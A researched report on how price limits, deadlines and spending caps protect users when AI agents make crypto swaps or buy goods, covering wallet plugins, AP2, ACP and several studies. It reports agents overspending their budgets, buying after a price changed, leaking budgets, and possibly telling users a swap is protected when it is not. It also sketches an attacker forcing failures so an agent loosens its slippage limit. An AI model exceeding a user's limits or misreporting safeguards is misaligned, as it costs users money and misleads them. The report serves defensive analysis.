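Base publishes plugins that let a chat assistant prepare swaps. Its *Uniswap Plugin* sets the slippage tolerance automatically unless the user chooses one. It instructs the model to ask for confirmation above 1%, warn of a likely sandwich attack above 5%, and make the user confirm the exact number again above 20%. The *o1.exchange Plugin*, for another trading service, has a looser default of 3%, with a warning above 5% and confirmation above 10%.

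In both plugins, the user approves ordinary swaps through a separate link that the model does not control. This is a stronger safeguard than the written instructions, but it protects the user from a loose limit only if the approval screen shows the minimum amount the user would receive.

The o1.exchange plugin has two further weaknesses. Its examples turn on a setting called `mevProtection`, which has no effect on standard swaps because they go through the public mempool. A model could therefore tell a user that a swap is protected when it is not. Researchers have found few real sandwich attacks on Base, but the plugin also trades on another blockchain, BSC. The second weakness is that the plugin instructs the model to decode the raw transaction itself if no suitable library is available. That data includes the signed minimum, and a language model can miscopy a long string of digits.

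Wallet companies also offer command-line tools, which an agent operates by typing instructions. In MetaMask's *Swap and bridge tokens*, the agent requests a quote with an optional slippage tolerance, shows the quote to the user, and executes it after the user confirms. Trust Wallet's *CLI Reference* lists a default slippage tolerance of 1% and a maximum of 50%.

| Tool | Default tolerance | Deadline | Who can change the tolerance | Highest tolerance the software accepts |
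|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentKit | 1% | No setting listed | The developer, or the model if the developer allows it | 100% |
| Code written with Uniswap's skill | 0.5% in the examples | 20 or 30 minutes in the examples | The developer, or the model writing the code | 100% |
| Base's Uniswap plugin | Automatic | No setting listed | The user, through the model | 100% |
| Base's o1.exchange plugin | 3% | No setting listed | The user or the model | Not stated |
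| MetaMask's command-line tool | Not stated | The quote expires | The user or the model | Not stated, but it can reject a tolerance as too high |
| Trust Wallet's command-line tool | 1% | No setting listed | The user or the model | 50% |

A maximum slippage built into a tool applies even if the model ignores its instructions, but 50% is too high to give much protection. An AgentKit tool that nud3l (2026) proposed for swapping tokens into bitcoin caps slippage at 10%.

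### What wallet policies limit

A wallet can enforce its own rules before it signs anything, whatever the model requests. Coinbase's *Policy Engine* lets developers restrict a transaction's dollar value, destination, network and some of the arguments in its data. The swap examples in Coinbase's *EVM Policies* set a $100 limit or restrict the network. Neither document lists a rule for slippage tolerance.

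MetaMask's rules omit the same thing. According to MetaMask's *Trading modes*, the recommended Guard Mode scans for threats, restricts networks and addresses, and limits how much can leave the wallet in 24 hours. Beast Mode keeps only the threat scanning.

These limits apply to what the wallet pays, not to what it receives. Under a $100 limit, an agent can therefore swap $100 of USDC for tokens worth $1. In an example from MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, an agent swaps $10 of USDC for ether and then swaps the ether for another token. MetaMask counts this as $20, although the wallet may still hold tokens worth almost $10. MetaMask does not count signed messages such as Permit2 approvals, which can also let somebody withdraw tokens.

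A spending limit still caps the total loss. Circle, which issues USDC, limits its agent wallets to 100 USDC a month unless the owner sets another amount. Coinbase advises people to give an agent a separate portfolio containing only what they are willing to risk. Someone who follows this advice can lose the whole portfolio to bad prices, but nothing else.

Coinbase's rules for transaction data could catch some bad minimums. In principle, a developer could require the minimum in a version 2 swap to be above a fixed number, which would block a minimum of zero. But a fixed number does not change with the market or the size of the swap. The Universal Router also packs the terms of each swap into strings of bytes, so a rule for simple numbers cannot check them.

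A more useful policy would use a reference price to compare the value of the signed minimum with the value of the tokens the wallet is paying. Coinbase and MetaMask already estimate the dollar value of what leaves a wallet, but they would also have to read the minimum rather than rely on a simulation. If a swap of 10 X has a minimum of zero, a simulation on the undisturbed example pool still returns 9.066 Y, so the trade looks fair.

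### Loosening the limit after a failure

In its skill for coding agents, Uniswap advises them to "Increase slippageTolerance or retry" when a swap fails because the price has moved. MetaMask gives its human users similar advice, and its agent tool lets the model change the tolerance, the amount or the token if no quote is available. A person who keeps raising the tolerance may eventually wonder why the swap keeps failing, but an agent can repeat the step within seconds. An agent that starts at 0.5% and doubles the tolerance after each failure reaches 64% after seven failures.

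A swap that keeps failing at a slippage tolerance of 0.5% probably has some problem other than ordinary price movement. In Heimbach and Wattenhofer's simulation of the USDC–WETH pool, only 253 of 120,000 swaps failed at that tolerance. If failures were independent, two in a row would happen about once in 225,000 attempts. They are not fully independent, since prices stay volatile for a while, so repeated failures are somewhat more likely than this calculation implies.

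Uniswap's *Error message* lists two ways a token can make a swap fail. The token's creator may have written its contract so that nobody else can sell it, in which case raising the slippage tolerance won't help. Or the token may charge a fee on each trade that its creator can change, and the swap fails until the tolerance is higher than the fee. If an agent always loosens its limit after a failure, a dishonest creator could exploit it by raising the fee each time it tries again.

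A sandwich attacker could do something similar. With a tolerance of 1%, the attacker's best profit from the swap of 10 X is 0.106 X. The attacker could instead buy slightly too much, so that the swap fails, and then sell again at a loss of about 0.003 X. If the agent then retried with a 5% tolerance, the attacker could take about 0.53 X. Forcing the failure would be profitable even if the agent only occasionally loosened its limit, provided that no rival attacked the second attempt first. This attack is hypothetical, but it needs no more skill than an ordinary sandwich attack.

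Even an agent that keeps the same percentage can weaken the limit, because the minimum moves with each new quote. In the example pool, a single retry after somebody else's swap of 1 X would lower the minimum from 8.975 Y to 8.807 Y, which is 2.9% below the quote the person approved. After several failures in a falling market, the agent could accept a price far below any the person has seen.

The agent should therefore keep the original minimum of 8.975 Y for every attempt and ask the person before going lower. Ordinary price movements will seldom prevent the swap under this rule. If one attempt in 20 fails by chance, three attempts at the same minimum will all fail about one time in 8,000. If the market has really fallen, the swap will keep failing, and the person can decide whether to accept the new price.

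Base's o1.exchange plugin includes the instruction "Never silently increase slippage", but relies on the model to obey it. Ordinary software could enforce the same rule by storing the approved minimum and refusing to sign a swap with a lower minimum. Chainflip's *SDK Params* describes a related approach for swaps between blockchains. The developer sets a tolerance and a time limit, for example 100 six-second blocks, or 10 minutes. If the service cannot complete the swap within those limits, it refunds the deposit.

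### Evidence from real agents

There is little public evidence of how often AI agents set bad limits or how much they lose. The manuals for these tools contain warnings about mistakes, but no data on losses or test results.

The best documented losses of 2026, the Aave swap and the theft from the trading bot Jaredfromsubway.eth, involved conventional software. They show that automated systems can misjudge a trade badly, but not how a language model would have behaved.

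The manuals also give a biased picture of which mistakes are common. Uniswap's skill lists problems developers had when connecting real software to its swap service, such as badly formatted requests and expired quotes. Nearly all of these problems produce an error message. Developers are less likely to report a swap that succeeds at a poor price, because nothing alerts them to it.

MetaMask warns agents not to execute a swap with a "fabricated or expired quote ID". That mistake is harmless because MetaMask's software does not recognise the ID and sends no transaction. If an agent instead made up a slippage tolerance of 20%, software that allows tolerances that high would treat it as the user's choice.

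## When do price limits and expiries work for agents that buy for people?

Agents also shop for ordinary goods and services, and payment companies have given them safeguards similar to those of a swap. A person who lets an agent book a hotel room for up to $408 within ten minutes has set a maximum input and a deadline. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, are two published standards that describe how to record such an approval.

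### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for secure sign-in. A person gives approval through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the agent may do. In version 0.1, an Intent Mandate recorded the person's instructions and a Cart Mandate recorded the final order. In Docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, a third-party implementation, the shopping agent sends the Intent Mandate to the seller's agent, so the seller would see any budget it contained.

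Version 0.2 separates the budget from the order. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a Checkout Mandate states what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. A Payment Mandate states how much the agent may pay, and goes to the credential provider (such as a digital wallet), the card network and the seller's payment processor. A person who is present at checkout signs mandates for the exact order. A person who will be away signs "open" mandates, which contain limits, and the purchase then works as follows:

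1. A screen run by ordinary software, with no language model involved, shows the limits to the person, who approves them.
2. The agent puts together an order, and the seller signs a record of the items and the total.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that order. They include a hash of the seller's record, a code that would change if the seller altered anything in it.
4. The credential provider compares the amount with the person's limits and releases a payment token.
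5. The seller compares the order with the Checkout Mandate and passes the token to its processor, which checks the Payment Mandate before taking the money.

The price cap is the `max` field of the `payment.amount_range` limit, and the expiry is the `exp` field. In AP2's sample purchase, the person allows up to $200 for a pair of sneakers within one hour, and the agent signs an order for $199 about 20 seconds later.

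AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, but it requires neither an expiry nor a cap. Some tasks need a long expiry. One of AP2's examples is an instruction to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. That approval might have to last for weeks, and if the tickets cost $300 each, the agent could still spend the remaining $400.

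The documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the cap as a whole number of cents, but one example sets it to 100.50, which would be about a dollar. The definition of `payment.budget`, a limit on total spending, gives no unit, and its example is 1000.00. If a developer wrote 40800 to mean $408 and the wallet read it as dollars, the agent could spend up to a hundred times the intended limit.

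The seller normally doesn't see the cap in version 0.2. But AP2 lets a seller act as its own payment processor or credential provider, and a seller that did so would receive the Payment Mandate. The limits also depend on adoption, because in the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for agents' dealings with shops, AP2 mandates apply only if both the shop and the agent's platform support them.

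### OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol

In the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), the agent opens a checkout session with the seller. The agent's platform then sends the buyer's card details to a payment provider, together with an "allowance" that restricts how the seller can use them. The provider returns a token, which the seller charges instead of the card. The example in ACP's *Delegate payment* allows one charge of up to 10000 cents ($100), by one seller, in one checkout session, and sets an expiry time. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* links to a version of the specification dated April 17, 2026.

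Adyen, a payment provider, defines the maximum as the most that the payment method can be charged. The provider holds the allowance, so it can refuse a charge that is too large or too late. The seller needs only the token, which it includes in its payment request. Worldpay, another provider, describes this process for purchases through ChatGPT. A seller that ran its own token service would also see the maximum.

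| | AP2 | ACP |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | `max` in `payment.amount_range` | `max_amount` |
| Expiry | `exp` | `expires_at` |
| Permitted seller | `payment.allowed_payees` and `checkout.allowed_merchants` | `merchant_id` |
| Permitted purchase | `checkout.line_items` | `checkout_session_id` |
| Number of uses | One, unless `payment.agent_recurrence` allows more | One (`reason` is `one_time`) |
| Who checks the cap | The credential provider, the network if it is involved, and the seller's processor | The payment provider |
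| When they check it | Before releasing the token, and again before taking payment | When the seller charges the token |

The two standards differ in what they prove about the buyer's consent. In AP2, either the person or the company that provides the agent signs the limits. Adyen's version of ACP authenticates the request with a secret key that Adyen shares with the platform, which proves that the platform sent the $408 limit but not that a person approved it.

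### Five conditions that swaps meet

A minimum output and a deadline protect a swap well because the swap meets five conditions, which an agent's purchase meets only in part.

| Condition | Token swap | Agent's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| One number measures the outcome | Yes, the amount of a chosen token | No, the price is only part of it |
| Somebody the agent can't override checks the limit at execution | Yes, the router | Yes, if a payment company enforces it |
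| The whole action succeeds or fails together | Yes | No, payment and delivery are separate |
| Failure is cheap | Usually | Usually, unless the item sells out |
| The approval works once | Yes | It depends on who keeps count |

Every unit of a token is worth the same, so 9 Y is always better than 8.9 Y, but a $390 hotel room may be worse than a $400 one. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market described below, a rule that always chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes did worse than most of the commercial AI models because it ignored other requirements, such as parking.

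AP2 is strongest on independent checking. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page takes control of an agent, so they treat every language model as a possible attacker and require ordinary code to perform all the checks. The agent can't raise the cap without invalidating the signature on it, and the seller can't change the total without detection after the agent signs, because the hash would no longer match. In ACP, the platform writes the cap, so the cap is only as reliable as the platform's separation between the model and the code that requests the token.

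A payment can succeed even if the hotel has no room left. AP2 produces separate receipts for the order and the payment, which help settle disputes. But neither standard automatically cancels the payment when the seller fails to deliver. Trips that involve several sellers have a similar problem. Suppose an agent buys a non-refundable flight for $300 and then finds that the hotel has gone up to $450. The cap blocks the hotel booking but can't undo the flight. In contrast, a router that swaps through two pools cancels both trades if the final output is too low. AP2's current rule for matching items doesn't allow an agent to split one Checkout Mandate across several orders.

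A declined payment usually costs the buyer nothing directly, and there is no network fee. The main risk is losing the item. A trader whose swap fails can buy the same token a few seconds later, but an agent that misses a hotel's last room has to search again.

### A hotel room for up to $408

Suppose an agent finds a room for $400, and the person approves a payment of up to $408 (a 2% tolerance), to be made within ten minutes. In AP2, the cap would be 40800, in cents, and the expiry would be 600 seconds after the approval. The payment company would refuse a charge of $420, or a charge of $400 made after 11 minutes.

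The cap also covers taxes if it applies to the final payment. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how well online shops serve AI agents, explains that since May 2025 a US rule has required advertised prices for short-term lodging to show the total, which may leave out government charges. A room advertised at $400 could cost $448 with a 12% tax. If the cap were between those amounts, an agent that checked the advertised price would go ahead, but a payment company that checked the final charge would stop the purchase. Neither check would catch a local tax that the hotel collects at the front desk.

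**The hotel raises the price to $408.** If the hotel knows the cap, it can charge the full amount, just as a sandwich attacker pushes a swap to its minimum output. The person could remove the margin by approving exactly $400, but the agent would then have to ask again after every small increase. Suppose that in a share p of bookings the price rises by $8 or less for ordinary reasons, and that the margin saves the person an interruption worth c dollars to them. In a share q of bookings, the hotel takes the $8 only because the margin is there. The margin is then worthwhile if

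p × c > q × $8

If p is 5% and q is 10%, the person has to value avoiding an interruption at more than $16. A hotel could instead promise to hold the $400 price for ten minutes. That would give the buyer a free option, just as a trader with a pending swap gives one to others, so the hotel might charge for the hold or refuse.

Keeping the cap secret helps, but an agent's behavior can still reveal something about its budget. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a language model shop for headphones in up to four rounds of conversation with a seller's agent. Another model read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. In half of the 720 trials, the buyer's agent had a secret budget of between $50 and $500. In the other half, it had only a description of a customer (a consultant who travels often, for example) that was written to suggest one of the same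 amounts.

When the secret budget rose by $100, the estimate rose by only $21 on average, but it rose by $100 when the amount suggested by the description did. Removing details about the customer from the conversations lowered the second figure only to $93, because the agent's questions and choices were revealing enough. The estimates based on descriptions were still wrong by $48 on average, so a hotel could use them to decide whether to offer the agent a $250 room or a $400 one, but not to find an $8 margin. Alavi and Nozari suggest sending requests through an intermediary that hides who the customer is, though the agent could then tailor its search less closely.

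**The hotel provides a worse room for $400.** The price cap doesn't prevent this, because the price is within it. The person can name the room in the Checkout Mandate, which lists acceptable items by identifier and title. But the hotel assigns the identifier and also checks the order against the mandate, so a dishonest hotel could approve its own substitution. The signed order would then serve mainly as evidence in a dispute. Naming an exact room also makes the purchase more likely to fail, since the agent could not accept an identical room with a different identifier unless the person had listed it.

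Other terms, such as free cancellation, need a new type of limit, which AP2 lets developers define. A seller whose software doesn't recognize the limit must treat it as unmet, and the agent can then ask the person to approve the exact order. Each extra term therefore leaves the agent with fewer hotels to choose from or makes it ask the person for approval more often.

AP2 also has an optional minimum price, which swap routers lack. A minimum of $300 would stop the agent from paying $250 for what is probably a different room or a fraud, but it would also make the agent miss a genuine bargain.

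**The agent books twice.** The $408 cap applies to each payment, so if a confirmation gets lost and the agent books again, the person could pay $816. An agent that repeated the booking every 30 seconds until the approval expired could spend $8,160.

AP2 forbids the agent from reusing an open mandate until it has a signed receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed. The agent's own software must follow that rule, while payment companies may reject duplicates but don't have to. Setting `max_occurrences` to 1 is stricter, because whoever checks that limit has to count earlier uses. But if the person allows cards from two providers, each may count only its own payments. In ACP, the payment provider can refuse to charge the same token twice, but the platform could open a new checkout session and request another token.

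Strict counting also has a drawback. If the first booking failed and its receipt never arrives, the agent has to wait, and somebody else may book the room.

### Agents that act on outdated pages

Many agents buy things by reading a web page and clicking its buttons. In that case, the agent may be the only one checking the price, and the page can change while the model decides what to do. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

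*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. In one test, the user told the agent to buy a ticket if it cost $600 or less. The page showed $500 when the agent read it and changed to $700 before the agent clicked. All ten agents bought the ticket. They also failed every other test in which a price, bid or stock level changed. Three agents coped with pop-ups and shifting layouts because they identified a button by its place in the page's code instead of its position on the screen. This did not help when the button stayed the same and the price changed.

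The researchers then gave one agent a check that recorded changes to the page while the model was planning. If it found any just before the click, it canceled the action and alerted the user. The agent had failed all 14 tests without the check. With it, the agent passed all of them in ten attempts each. A written warning to watch for changes made no measurable difference. The check cut the period in which a change could go unnoticed from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds, and added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

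The remaining 0.13 seconds exist because the browser performs the check and the click separately. Jiang and colleagues propose letting an agent submit an action together with a condition, so the browser acts only if the condition still holds. A swap with a minimum output already works this way. A $600 cap enforced by a payment company would also have stopped the $700 purchase, without anyone monitoring the page.

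Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied agents that use software tools instead of web pages. They took 66 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and judged that in 56 of them the agent would check something that could change before it acted. They tried three defences with the model GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
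- An automatic detector found 25% of the vulnerable tool sequences in the benchmark's model solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
- Combining the check and the action in one tool cut the time between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

All three together reduced the share of completed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. These figures measure how often something could have gone wrong, not actual losses. Like Jiang and colleagues, Lilienthal and Hong had little success changing the instructions, and much more with software that moved the check closer to the action.

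There is still little evidence. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only these two papers in its category for the problem. Both measured whether agents could act on outdated information, but not how often ordinary shopping pages change between when an agent reads them and when it acts.

### Agents that shop within a budget

An agent may ignore its budget even when the price doesn't change. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate with one another over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. Each model played both buyer and seller. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% below the seller's wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. It was instructed to reject any deal it could not afford, but nothing outside the model enforced the budget.

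The share of deals over budget ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Models overspent only when the budget was below the retail price. These models are now well behind the best available, so current rates are probably lower. If a payment company had enforced the budget as a cap, no model would have overspent.

A cap would not have prevented the other losses. Buyers with large budgets bargained less, and their average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller than that of the buyers who bargained hardest, or about $36 on a $400 purchase. Several models paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller their budget when asked. The DeepSeek models and the newest GPT models in the study avoided this mistake.

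The person therefore doesn't have to tell the model the cap that the payment company enforces. The person could tell the agent to look for a room at $400 and give the $408 limit only to the wallet. The agent then could not reveal the extra $8 or bargain less hard because of it. But ordinary software would have to decide whether to accept a price of $405, because the model would treat it as too high.

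In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets with up to 100 agents acting for customers and 300 acting for businesses. Each customer wanted particular dishes or services and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. A purchase that lacked any of these counted as worthless, so a customer could lose the full price even when that price was reasonable.

All the models strongly favored the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better one. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. One small model, Qwen3-14b, sometimes kept buying without any clear criteria. A price cap on each purchase would not have solved any of these problems, but a limit on total spending would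 have contained the repeated buying.

### When to go back to the person

One response to these gaps is to ask the person again whenever anything changes. They approved a particular room on particular terms, and software may fail to identify which differences matter to them. A cancellation deadline that moves by a day could matter more than $20. A seller who knows that software ignores small changes can make many of them, and an extra $8 on each of 50 bookings comes to $400. For a purchase that nobody can reverse, sending the buyer a short message to avoid a mistake seems worthwhile.

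But a person who approves $408 has already indicated that an $8 difference is not worth an interruption. Many changes to a web page are also harmless, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements can trigger unnecessary alerts from their check. People who get many trivial alerts may stop reading them, and even a warning of a 99.9% loss did not stop the trader who used Aave.

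Asking also takes time, and the terms may change again before the person answers. If changes happen at random, once every τ minutes on average, and the person takes T minutes to reply, the expected number of requests before an answer arrives in time is

e^(T/τ)

If the price changed every 30 minutes on average, a person who takes 10 minutes to reply would get an average of 1.4 requests, while one who takes an hour would get 7.4 and the room might sell out first.

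The agent should therefore treat price differently from other terms. If the seller, room and conditions are the same and the total is no more than $408, the agent can go ahead, because the person has already decided about that case. If the seller, room or cancellation terms change, the agent should ask, because no number in the approval covers the difference. As with a retried swap, it should compare every new offer with the terms the person approved, not with the previous offer.
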